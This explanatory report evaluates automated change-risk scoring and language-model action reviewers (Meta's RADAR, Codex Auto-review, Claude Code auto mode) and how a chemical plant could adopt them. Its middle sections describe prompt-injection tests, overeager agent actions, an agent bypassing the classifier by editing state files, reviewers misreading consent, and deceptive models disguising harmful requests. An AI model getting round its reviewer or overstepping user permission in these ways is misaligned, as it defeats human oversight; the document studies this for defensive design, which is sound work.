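A freeze uses the score to stop the riskiest changes, while RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which Adams and colleagues described in May 2026, uses it to release the safest ones without waiting for a human reviewer. The score is one of several checks in RADAR, and a change must pass every check that applies.

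RADAR first checks where a change came from. A fixed script that makes the same mechanical edit everywhere, without a language model, needs approval only once. After that, its changes skip both the risk score and the language-model reviewer. Changes written by AI go through both. Many come from runbooks, which are stored instructions for one kind of task, such as removing unused code.

| Source of the change | Usual cut-off | Language-model reviewer | Other conditions |
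|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | none | no | one-off approval of the script |
| AI runbook with a strong record | P50 | yes | 60-day history, daily cap |
| Other AI runbook | P20 | yes | 60-day history, daily cap |
| Other AI-generated edits | P20 | yes | approved set-up |
| Human author | P5 | yes | eligible role, on-call team |

To qualify, a runbook needs 60 days without an incident, few reversals, few rejections by human reviewers and a minimum number of released changes. Two runbooks that make identical edits can therefore be treated differently if engineers have reversed changes made by one of them. Each runbook also has a daily cap, from 10 changes up to 2,000 for those with a good record. The cap limits how far a faulty instruction can spread before somebody notices.

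Some exclusions are hard triggers, which apply whatever the score. RADAR sends a change to human review if it touches open-source code, code covered by US financial-reporting law, or code that requires additional reviews. Meta also permanently blocks certain runbooks that have caused incidents or target sensitive areas. For human authors, RADAR also applies lists of forbidden phrases and file types, and it excludes any change that somebody has already rejected.

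The language-model reviewer checks the remaining changes. Its safe categories include formatting, documentation, added tests and the removal of unused code. The reviewer's confidence must be at least 8 out of 10, but any warning sign, such as a possible security flaw or a large structural change, sends the change to a human regardless of confidence.

An AI-written change that passes goes live after a delay, during which a human can reject it. A human author whose change passes can release it at once and have a colleague read it later. If the change also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to read it.

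One organisation within Meta has relaxed its cut-off for AI-written changes so far that the Diff Risk Score hardly filters them, and it relies on the language-model reviewer instead. RADAR's overall results therefore can't show how well the score works by itself.

### What RADAR's results can support

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes, with a peak of 25,000 in a day, and released 331,720 of them (62%). Engineers reversed the changes it reviewed at one-third the rate of other changes, and those it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. If other changes cause about two incidents per thousand, the reviewed changes would have caused roughly 21 incidents, compared with about 1,070 for the same number of other changes.

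These figures show that Meta can release a large number of changes this way without many incidents, but not that RADAR reviews as well as a person, because it selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, such as corrections to comments.

The cut-off alone could explain much of the gap. With the best measured model at P50, changes below the cut-off would have about one-eighth the incident rate of those above it. The exclusions, the runbook histories and the limit to safe categories could account for the rest, even if the language-model reviewer found no faults. A fair test would take changes that pass every check and send a random half to human reviewers. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes at random.

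The one-fiftieth figure also depends on what Meta counted, which was every change RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it did not release. If all the incidents came from released changes, the rate for those changes would be 1.6 times as high, or about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes. That is still low, but it is more relevant to someone deciding whether to let such a system release anything.

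The evidence for moving the cut-off is weaker. Meta relaxed it from P25 to P50, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that this raised the approval rate without making releases less safe, but they give no approval rate from before the move, so readers can't tell how much it rose. The reversal and incident rates they cite combine all 535,290 changes from before and after the move, so incidents could have doubled afterwards without showing up. Other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.

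The paper also claims that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% reduction would already bring the time to zero. The figure may mean that human-reviewed changes take 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make the reduction about 77%. If it means 3.3 times as long, the reduction is about 70%. The paper also reports a 35% reduction in median review time, which is at least possible. Simple changes would probably close faster under any system, so selection may explain part of either difference.

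### Learning from 149 failures

Most companies have far fewer recorded incidents than Meta. Kurup and colleagues worked with 149 risky changes and 2,831 safe ones from Amazon's Prime Video. They started from 377 incident reports, used a language model to find the changes identified as causes in each report, and had experts check the links between reports and changes from 2024 by hand. They also tested their method on 22,300 changes from public Apache software projects.

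The scorer uses 28 facts about the code change itself and nothing about its author or the project's history, so a new project can use it from the first day. A language model extracts most of these facts, such as how deeply the code nests one condition inside another. XGBoost, a model that combines many small decision trees, then turns the facts into a score.

Averaged over the two datasets, XGBoost had a recall (catch rate) of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.81. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged changes that are risky, and is low if either is low. On the Prime Video data, recall was 0.79 and precision 0.93, so XGBoost caught about 117 of the 149 risky changes and raised about nine false alarms. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge the same changes directly, it caught almost as many but raised more than 600 false alarms.

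The Prime Video scorer flagged about 4% of changes and caught 79% of the risky ones, while Meta's best model flagged 5% and caught 26%, but the Prime Video test was probably easier. Kurup and colleagues kept only clear-cut incidents, from the 40 software packages that had the most. They also split the data at random, so the training data could include changes made after the ones used for testing. They plan to test the scorer on later data and to run it in the background during live events. Until they do, it is safer to expect a similar scorer to have a catch rate closer to Meta's.

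The high precision also depends on Prime Video's 5% base rate. If the error rates stayed the same but the base rate were Meta's two incidents per thousand changes, precision would fall from 93% to about 32%.

Kurup and colleagues prefer recall to precision, so they flag any change that scores above 0.2 rather than the usual 0.5. But they chose 0.2 because it gave the highest F1, which weights recall and precision equally. On their own data, the scorer has higher precision than recall, the opposite of what they wanted. A second model, a random forest, had a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.81, and would have suited their preference better. A team that cares more about misses than false alarms should choose its threshold with a rule that gives recall more weight.

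The two companies also had different results about which facts matter. At Prime Video, the number of lines and files changed was a poor predictor, and removing such facts from the model did no harm. At Meta, Mockus and colleagues found that the number of lines changed was one of the best predictors. A new team should therefore test each fact on its own records before relying on it. *DRS-OSS* (2025) describes a tool that could serve as a starting point for software teams. It scores a proposed change, applies the team's own threshold and posts a label and a confidence score as a comment.

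### Carrying the method to physical design

A plant with 10,000 proposals a year and Meta's incident rate would record about 20 incidents a year. It would need more than seven years to collect as many examples as Kurup and colleagues had, and about 99 years to match Meta's training data. The plant would also need failures to test the scorer. If it set aside ten and the scorer caught eight, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

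The plant can collect more examples by recording hazards that people catch before they cause harm, such as near misses and failed pressure tests. The process engineer's refusal to raise the tank alarm is another example, and it includes a calculation that explains the danger. But a model trained on refusals learns what engineers object to, so it will also miss the hazards they overlook.

Several plants could pool their records. Meta's best model did almost as well in a part of the company that had supplied none of its training data, where it caught 39.4% of incidents by flagging the riskiest 10% of changes. But both parts of Meta use the same tools and investigate incidents in the same way. Plants would first have to agree on what counts as an incident and how to describe a design. Like Kurup and colleagues, they could describe the design itself, using facts such as the pressure, the fluid,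 the number of connected units and whether the change affects a safety device.

Slow failures are a harder problem because a weld, for example, can corrode for years before it leaks. A two-year-old pipe that hasn't failed isn't yet a reliable example of a safe design, so the plant would have to treat recent designs as unknown until they had been in service long enough for the likely faults to appear.

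For the same reason, a 60-day history would mean little for piping. Even in software, a clean record is limited evidence of safety. A source that has released 1,000 changes without an incident could still have a true incident rate as high as about 0.3%, which is above Meta's average. If the plant's assistant has had only 20 piping changes built without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%.

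The tank's alarm setting is a configuration value rather than code. Meta reports that configuration changes are another major cause of its incidents and that its models for them are at an earlier stage of development.

Other parts of RADAR need little or no training data. The plant could exclude safety devices from automatic release, limit how many valves the assistant may alter in a day, and hold each approved drawing for a week before anyone cuts metal. Meanwhile, it could record a trial score for every proposal, without acting on the scores, and compare them with what the engineers find.

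## Using a language model to score or judge a proposal

The plant has too few accidents to train a scorer on, but it could use a language model from the first day, because the model's developers give it written instructions instead of past examples. The model can also read material that a list of numerical facts leaves out, such as the engineer's original request. But its judgments have no built-in connection to real accident rates, so somebody has to measure how often it is wrong. Two of the best-documented reviewers of this kind check the actions of the coding agents Codex, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from Anthropic.

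### The parts of a language-model reviewer

Codex works in a sandbox where it can edit the project's files and run commands but can't use the network or change files elsewhere. It has to ask for approval before doing anything outside the sandbox. At first, only the user could answer these requests, but in March 2026 OpenAI's developers added an option to send them to a separate language model. *Add guardian approval MVP*, the code change that introduced this reviewer, contains the whole design.

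The reviewer follows a written policy about a page long. Its main instruction is to look for a risk of irreversible damage to the user or the organisation. Most of the rest covers cases that a model might otherwise judge too strictly or too leniently. For example, sending private data to an outside system is always risky, but an action isn't high risk just because it involves a file outside the project folder. A user's explicit request for the exact action lowers the risk considerably, though it doesn't excuse an obvious data leak or damage to the system. The plant would have to write its own policy, which might rate any change to an overflow alarm as high risk unless the proposal states how long the tank takes to overflow.

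OpenAI's program gives the reviewer the exact action and a shortened record of the session. The record includes the user's messages, because they show what the user authorised, and up to 40 recent entries from the agent, such as messages, commands and their results. The program removes the middle of long entries and marks the gap, and the policy requires the reviewer to be more cautious when something is missing. If the user's messages alone are too long, the program drops the whole record, and the reviewer starts with only the action. The reviewer can look up further facts but can't change anything.

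For the tank alarm, the evidence would have to include the filling rate and the time operators need to close the valve. Even a very good model couldn't repeat the process engineer's calculation if it were given only the change from 80 to 90.

The model's answer has a fixed form so that a program can act on it. The first Codex reviewer had to return a risk level (low, medium or high), a risk score from 0 to 100, a rationale, and a list of evidence with the relevance of each item. In one of the developers' tests, the sample answer for an agent that wants to upload a documentation fix gives a medium risk level and a score of 35, and cites the user's request for that upload. The program approved any action that scored below 80 and denied the rest.

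Neither the policy nor the answer format defined what a score of 80 meant. A comment in the code describes the scheme as approving low- and medium-risk actions, but the program checked only the number against the threshold. An action rated "high" with a score of 75 would therefore have gone ahead. If the plant asks for both a grade and a number, it should define which numbers belong to each grade and reject any answer where the two don't match.

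OpenAI gave the reviewer 90 seconds to answer. If it ran out of time, crashed or returned something unreadable, the program recorded a score of 100 and denied the action. A denial does little harm when a coding agent can try again a minute later. At the plant, it could hold up an urgent repair overnight, so a failed review should send the proposal to the process engineer rather than cancel it.

*Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026), an independent guide, says Codex still denies an action when the review times out. But OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, says Codex now reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe. The plant should also record timeouts separately, because counting them as flagged proposals would make a slow network look like a rise in the false-alarm rate.

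### From a number to two ratings

Later versions of the Codex reviewer no longer report a number. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI*, another independent guide, lists the new fields: the outcome, a risk level from low to critical, a rating of the user's authorisation from unknown to high, and a rationale. In the guide's example, the agent tries to give administrator rights to an account, and the reviewer denies the action, rating it high risk with low authorisation.

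The two ratings match OpenAI's rule that enough user authorisation can outweigh a high risk. OpenAI's product documentation does not explain the change of format.

Two ratings make the log more informative than a single score. In the first version, a user's request lowered the risk score, so a score of 40 could mean a harmless action or a destructive one that the user had ordered. Suppose the process engineer tells the plant's assistant to drain a tank for inspection, and the assistant proposes opening the drain valve. Draining the wrong tank would do the same harm whether or not she had asked for it. With two ratings, the plant can count how many dangerous actions the reviewer approved because someone had requested them. It can also require a second signature for these actions, which it can't do if a single score doesn't distinguish them from harmless ones.

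Without a numeric score, an operator can't make the reviewer slightly stricter by lowering a threshold from 80 to 75, and has to rewrite the policy instead. OpenAI lets companies and individual users do this, and advises them to start from the full default text. The effect of a new sentence is much harder to predict than that of a new threshold, so the plant would need to rerun old proposals through the reviewer after each edit.

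### OpenAI's test results

OpenAI released the reviewer to users in April 2026 as Auto-review. A week later, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) published four main results in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests to act outside the sandbox | 99.1% approved |
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% denied |
| Synthetic prompt injections | 99.3% denied |
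| Sessions from a harder monitoring benchmark | 96.1% had at least one action denied |

An overeager action goes further than the user wanted, for example by deleting something permanently or weakening a security setting. A prompt injection diverts an agent from the user's task through an instruction planted in a web page or file that the agent reads.

OpenAI's 99.1% is the share of user-approved requests that the reviewer also approved, so a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. The figure is also weak evidence that the approvals were right, because users sometimes approve commands they don't fully understand, as Trębacz and colleagues note.

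Most actions never reach the reviewer. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under the old arrangement, the user would have been interrupted 720 times instead of three.

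The catch rates come from synthetic cases because OpenAI's own traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Trębacz and colleagues don't state how many cases they used, so readers can't estimate how much chance might have affected the results. The 99.3% catch rate covers only three types of attack, which are running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data to an outside system. When OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, the catch rate fell to 90.2%. OpenAI says the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed.

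That explanation may be correct, but it means the catch rate depends on who decides what is serious and when. If the plant's engineers look at the misses first and then agree that most were minor, almost any reviewer will appear to do well. They should label the test cases before they see the reviewer's answers.

The 96.1% comes from a more lenient test, in which the reviewer succeeds if it denies any action in a session, even if that action isn't the harmful one. It also gets several chances per session, whereas a reviewer of piping drawings may get only one.

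Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security" and report that OpenAI's testers found cases where the reviewer wrongly approved commands. They also warn against relying on it to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

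The sandbox has to be safe without relying on the reviewer. A simulation of the plant's control software would be a good sandbox, because a mistake there can't open a real valve. Letting the assistant edit only a few files would not make the live control system a suitable sandbox.

The results also come from a reviewer using one model, GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting. OpenAI found that more powerful models were better at recognising risk and understanding what the user wanted. A plant that changes the model should expect different error rates and repeat its tests, even if the new model is supposed to be better.

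### Claude Code's two-stage classifier

In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic's reviewer also checks only some of the agent's actions. The agent can read and search files without review, and it can edit files inside the project without review because the user can inspect and undo those edits later. A language model that Anthropic calls a classifier reviews shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

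The classifier has more than twenty rules for blocking actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on untrusted code or services, or bypass a review. Users can add rules and exceptions and list the systems they trust. By default, the classifier trusts only the project the user is working on.

Claude Code's classifier has two stages, and only the second reasons before it answers. The second stage judges only the actions that the stricter first stage has flagged, and Claude Code blocks an action only if both stages flag it. The second stage therefore can't catch anything the first one missed. It can remove false alarms, but it can also clear actions that the first stage was right to flag. Anthropic measured the size of both effects.

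| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it multiplies misses by about 2.6 on the real cases and 3.2 on the synthetic ones. These figures are only approximate because there are just 52 real cases. Judging each of them once couldn't produce a 6.6% miss rate, since three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

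In the earlier plant example, the two stages together flagged 83 hazardous proposals and 40 harmless ones. The first stage alone would flag about 93 hazardous proposals and 842 harmless ones. At half an hour each, the 812 additional reviews would take about 406 hours and give the engineers a chance to stop ten more hazards, or about one per 40 hours of work. A programmer would probably switch off a reviewer that stopped one harmless command in twelve, but a chemical plant might decide that preventing an overflow is worth a week of an engineer's time. The plant should therefore do this calculation before copying the second stage.

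#### Why the classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and other operations the agent requests. Anthropic removes the agent's messages, because an agent can write a persuasive reason for doing something the user never authorised. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, such as web pages, because they may contain prompt injections. A separate program checks those results before the agent reads them.

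Anthropic compared giving the classifier the user's messages and the tool calls with two alternatives. When the classifier was also given the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on the overeager actions, possibly because the record was longer and the agent's own account influenced the decision. When it was given only the tool calls, it had the lowest miss rate but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

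OpenAI's reviewer sees more than Anthropic's, including the messages the agent shows the user and the results of its tool calls, though not its hidden reasoning. Under the first version's policy, the reviewer had to treat all of this as untrusted evidence and never as instructions. OpenAI therefore relies on the reviewer to resist misleading text, while Anthropic tries to keep such text from reaching its own reviewer. The two companies' published tests use different cases, so they can't show which approach works better.

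Without tool results, the classifier can't always tell whether the agent invented a detail. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have found it in a list or made it up. Anthropic says that the classifier rarely needs the results, which is plausible for commands, since uploading a file of passwords to an unknown website is dangerous whatever the agent read beforehand. But in an engineering proposal, whether a change from 80% to 90% is dangerous depends on the filling rate and the valve's position. The plant could remove the assistant's arguments from the record but supply these measurements directly from its own instruments and drawings.

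#### Recognising danger but misjudging consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as permission. For instance, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the instructions, but every rewrite did more harm than good.

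The same mistake could easily happen at the plant. If the process engineer asks the assistant to stop the nuisance alarms on the storage tank, she probably hasn't agreed to a higher alarm level, let alone to switching the alarm off. A second model might not solve the problem, because she didn't specify in her message which changes she would accept. Requiring her to approve the specific tag number and value would be safer.

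### An independent test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) was the first independent evaluation of auto mode. The researchers wrote 128 requests for tasks in deploying and running software. Each made the user's aim clear but left open which items the agent should change, how far the effects could spread or how risky the action was. The agent's attempts produced 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared the decision on each one with a reference answer.

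Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). One reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which never reached the classifier. In cleanup tasks, when the usual command wasn't available, the agent often edited a file that recorded the system's state. The edit had the same effect as the command but bypassed the classifier, and the miss rate on those tasks was 92.9%.

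The skipped edits don't account for all the misses. For the 160 actions that the classifier did judge, it missed 70.3% of the hazardous ones. If every hazardous file edit went through, the two miss rates imply the following for each 100 hazardous actions:

Skipped the classifier: about 36
Reached the classifier and went ahead: about 45
Reached the classifier and were blocked: about 19

Sending the edits to the classifier too would therefore have reduced the overall miss rate only to about 70%, assuming it judged them as it judged the other actions.

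The false-alarm rate among the 160 actions was 31.9%. The classifier flagged 29.7% of the hazardous actions, so it was no more likely to flag a hazardous action than a harmless one. On these tasks, its decisions did not help identify which actions matched the reference answers. The sample was small enough that the test could have missed a moderate ability to distinguish them, but the result does not support using the classifier to settle ambiguous requests.

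### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

Anthropic tested different kinds of action from Ji and colleagues. Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it, so the set excludes hazards that both missed. The classifier may miss those hazards too, so 17% could be too low even for Anthropic's own staff. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose requests in which the limits of permission were unclear, so their 81% is probably too high for ordinary work. They attribute the gap to the difference in workload and don't consider the results contradictory.

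The two figures also measure different parts of the system. Anthropic reports the 17% as the classifier's own miss rate, while the 81% includes actions that never reached the classifier. The closest comparison is between 17% and 70.3%, which still differ by about 53 percentage points.

The plant couldn't use either figure to predict how many hazards a reviewer would miss unless it knew what share of its hazards came from ambiguous requests. If none did, a reviewer with these error rates would miss 17 of the plant's 100 hazards. If a tenth did, it would miss about 23, and if half did, about 49. Before the assistant starts designing, the plant could reduce this share by rejecting any request that doesn't name the equipment, the permitted change and the limits of the work.

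### Later versions and tests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that the classifier would check new sessions by default on several subscription plans. By then Anthropic had addressed some of the design's earlier weaknesses. The classifier now checks whether a project has unsaved work before judging a command that might discard it, and whether an upload's destination is public, private or trusted. This information comes from the software environment, so the classifier gets more context without relying on the agent's account.

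Anthropic also introduced "hard denies" for actions that auto mode should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside system. The user's permission can't override a hard deny, so the classifier can't make its usual mistake about consent. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A hard deny serves a similar purpose to a hard trigger, but a model may still have to recognise that the action is forbidden.

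Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company in the UK, to test the changes. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones, which Anthropic used to improve the classifier. Apollo then tested it on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

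The results on the unseen attacks are more convincing, because the classifier could have improved on the shared ones by being fitted to known examples. Anthropic doesn't report whether false alarms increased. A classifier can catch more attacks by blocking more of everything, so a lower miss rate alone doesn't prove better judgment. Auto mode blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands in a separate trial, which Anthropic also used to test human approvers.

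Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with Codex Auto-review. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, for a total of 720 attempts per model and setting.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without the reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

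The Claude models did better, but the test provides little evidence about auto mode itself, because almost no attacks succeeded even when it was off. In Codex, successful attacks fell by about 69%, from 137 to 42. The test is therefore better evidence that OpenAI's reviewer is useful than that Anthropic's is, although it also shows that OpenAI's agent needed a reviewer more.

The 69% reduction isn't directly comparable to the much higher 99.3% catch rate in OpenAI's own prompt-injection test. OpenAI measured how often the reviewer denied a harmful action it was asked to review, while Trajectory Labs measured whether the whole attack succeeded. Some harmful actions in the Trajectory Labs test may never have triggered a review. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, which lacked safeguards that both companies build into theirs. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had since released a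 new version of Auto-review that could change the result.

OpenAI was still changing the reviewer in September. *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.5 & alpha.6* (2026) reports that pre-release versions changed when it runs. Claude Code still exempts file edits. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an October study that used auto mode for comparison, reports that file operations already allowed inside the working folder skip the classifier. So the largest coverage gap that Ji and colleagues found remains, and nobody appears to have repeated their test on the newer classifier.

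### Should fixed rules or a model decide?

Amazon Web Services's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* instead advises developers to let fixed rules determine the risk tier. A language model may contribute an assessment, but the rules must check it again before it has any effect. The model may be exposed to the same untrusted material as the request it is judging, and that material could cause it to rate a dangerous request as low-risk.

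AWS suggests basing the rules on the type of operation, the resource it affects, and facts about the request such as its source, timing and any recent anomalies. Reading data could then proceed automatically, a low-risk change would need one reviewer, and deleting data or moving money would need a stricter procedure. At the plant, a rule might send every change to a shut-off valve to outside review, however reassuring the description of the change. The plant could also test the rule completely, because the same input always gives the same answer.

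Fixed rules cover only the cases their writers thought of. A rule about the shut-off valve doesn't apply if the assistant changes the level sensor that triggers the valve. An engineer could add the sensor to the rule, then its power supply and the software that averages its readings, but could never be certain the list was complete. A language model that reads the control diagram might detect the sensor's connection to the valve without having a rule for it. It is also hard to write a rule that determines whether a vague request covers a particular action, although the misses in both tests of auto mode suggest that a language model often can't judge this either.

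Ji and colleagues' test exposed failures in a fixed rule as well as in the model. The rule exempted project edits from the model's review, on the reasonable assumption that users can undo them. About 36 of every 100 hazardous actions got through under this exemption without the model judging them. A plant that adopts AWS's advice has to examine its rules for automatic release at least as carefully as its rules for escalation.

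Both coding agents combine rules with a model. OpenAI allows certain harmless commands outright and blocks or escalates certain dangerous ones, so the reviewer handles only some commands. Claude Code applies the user's permission rules before it consults the classifier, except that auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to allow almost every command. Unlike in AWS's design, the model's approval is enough for an action to go ahead when the rules don't settle the case.

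How a plant combines its fixed rules with a language model can matter more than how good either one is. Suppose the rules flag half of the plant's 100 hazards, the model flags 83% of the hazards it is given, and the two make their mistakes independently.

If either one can escalate a proposal: 0.50 × 0.17 = 8.5% missed
If the model can clear what the rules flag: 1 − (0.50 × 0.83) = 58.5% missed

The same rules and the same model produce about nine misses a year in the first arrangement and about 59 in the second. Claude Code resembles the second in one respect, because its classifier sees only the actions that the fixed rules don't already allow. The first arrangement raises more false alarms, since either part can cause one. It would also prevent fewer misses if the rules and the model tended to overlook the same hazards, as they are likely to do with a slow leak that neither the plant's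 engineers nor the model's developers had considered.

It would be safer for the plant to let the model raise a proposal's tier but never lower it. The decision table would set the minimum tier from severity, likelihood and reversibility. The model would read the full proposal and could raise the tier, giving a rationale for the process engineer to check. A misleading document could still cause the model to miss something, but it couldn't cancel an escalation the table required.

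## Testing whether scores are repeatable and agree with experts

If a language model scores the tank-alarm change at 55 on one run and 25 on the next, whether the process engineer sees it depends on chance. Before relying on a scorer, the plant should measure its repeatability, which is how close its scores are when it scores the same proposal again, and how closely those scores match experts' scores. Repeatable scores can still differ from every expert's, because the scorer may make the same mistake each time.

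### A test on past proposals

The plant could begin with about 200 old proposals. A random sample of that size would contain only about two hazardous ones, so the plant should add known hazards and some proposals that engineers found hard to judge. It should also remove any record of the original decisions, because the model could copy them.

At least three experts score every proposal on the same written scale, without seeing each other's scores. They can discuss differences afterward, but the plant should keep the original scores. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists scored possible faults independently, and the team then agreed on final scores without recording how much the original scores had differed. A reader can't tell from the final list whether a third physicist would have changed it.

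The scorer rates each proposal several times under identical conditions. The plant then rewords the proposals without changing their content and has the scorer rate them again. For example, "raise the alarm from 80% to 90%" could become "the alarm, now set at 80%, would move to 90%". The plant repeats the whole test whenever it changes the model or its instructions.

The plant should report the repeated runs separately from the comparison with experts, as *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) does for two small language models. Each model scored every item three times from 0 to 100, and one measure was the share of items that received the same score all three times. This standard is strict on a 100-point scale, so the plant should also report the typical difference in scores between runs and how often a proposal changed tier.

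Experts and models should both be able to answer that a proposal gives too little information to judge, and the plant should count this answer like any other. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of how language models diagnose pupils' maths mistakes, keeps such answers in its statistics because dropping them would hide whether a model withholds a diagnosis when there is too little evidence.

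### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two engineers independently sort 100 proposals into high and low risk.

| | Second engineer: high | Second engineer: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer: high | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| First engineer: low | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The raters agreed on 92 of 100 proposals, but most of those were proposals that almost anyone would call low risk. Of the ten proposals that at least one rater called high risk, they agreed on only two.

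Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected if each engineer had picked six proposals at random.

Expected agreement: (0.06 × 0.06) + (0.94 × 0.94) = 0.887
Kappa: (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each engineer had called half the proposals high risk and they had still agreed on 92 out of 100, kappa would have been 0.84.

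Raw agreement can look high even when it is worse than chance. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of two raters who each put 95% of items in the same class. They would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so 90% observed agreement is slightly worse than chance.

For scales with more than two grades, weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. This suits the plant, where confusing release with outside review is more serious than confusing neighbouring tiers. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha measure agreement among more than two raters, and alpha can also be calculated when some scores are missing.

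Many researchers describe kappa using bands proposed by Landis and Koch. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) lists them as fair (0.21 to 0.40), moderate (0.41 to 0.60), substantial (0.61 to 0.80) and almost perfect (above 0.80). These labels don't account for the consequences of a disagreement. A kappa of 0.7 might be high enough for deciding what an engineer reads first but far too low for releasing changes to a shut-off valve. *Agreement Is Not Validity* uses 0.70 as its benchmark but doesn't treat it as a universal standard.

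Kappa is also unreliable in small samples. If the second engineer had swapped one of her high-risk choices for one of her colleague's, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.47. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares one person's severity grades for 18 software defects with the majority grade from four language models. Raw agreement was 72% and kappa was 0.458, but the 95% confidence interval for kappa ran from 0.008 to 0.811, which is from almost no agreement beyond chance to almost perfect agreement.

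### How far experts agree with one another

Before the plant can judge a model against its experts, it needs to know how much those experts disagree with each other. The most detailed evidence on expert disagreement comes from CVSS. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work, each of whom scored four security flaws from written descriptions.

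The participants disagreed most about scope, which is whether damage can spread beyond the flawed component. For each flaw tested on this question, about 60% said it couldn't and 40% said it could. With that split, two people picked at random agree 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses. Participants agreed slightly more about where the attacker must be. For a flaw in the Chrome browser, about 70% said the attacker could be anywhere on the network, and 30% said the attack had to be local.

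Wunder and colleagues chose common flaws and questions that experienced users had already called troublesome, so their results probably overstate disagreement across CVSS as a whole. Years of CVSS experience made no measurable difference to accuracy, but participants who consulted the official documents while scoring did better. About 30% of participants had never read those documents.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, mixed with two that were new to them. 68% put at least one repeated flaw in a different severity band than before. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed band. 27 moved up and 24 moved down, so most of the change looks like noise rather than a general shift towards stricter or more lenient scoring. Some of these changes may have been small, since a slight difference in score can move a flaw into another band.

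FMEA ratings also vary widely between people, which several hospitals have measured while using FMEA to find possible faults in radiotherapy. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British centre independently rated 34 possible faults in lung treatment. For half of the faults, their ratings for severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than five points on a ten-point scale. A detection rating of 9 instead of 3 triples the RPN.

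Multiplying the ratings also magnifies smaller differences between assessors. If one engineer gives a fault 4 on all three ratings and another gives it 6, the RPNs are 64 and 216. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) cites a study in which RPNs from experienced assessors varied by a factor of ten. The report adds that people find it hard to separate occurrence from detection because they disagree about when a fault counts as detected in time.

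Differences between raters can greatly change which faults are escalated. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, one rater's highest RPN was 90 and another's was 420. Some raters skipped faults they felt unable to assess, which may explain part of the gap. The surface-guided radiotherapy team examined every fault with an RPN of at least 100. At that threshold, the rater whose highest RPN was 90 would have escalated nothing. Averaging scores across raters removes some of the extremes. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, individual RPNs from one group ranged from 1 to 320, while the group's average for each fault ranged from 2 to 207.

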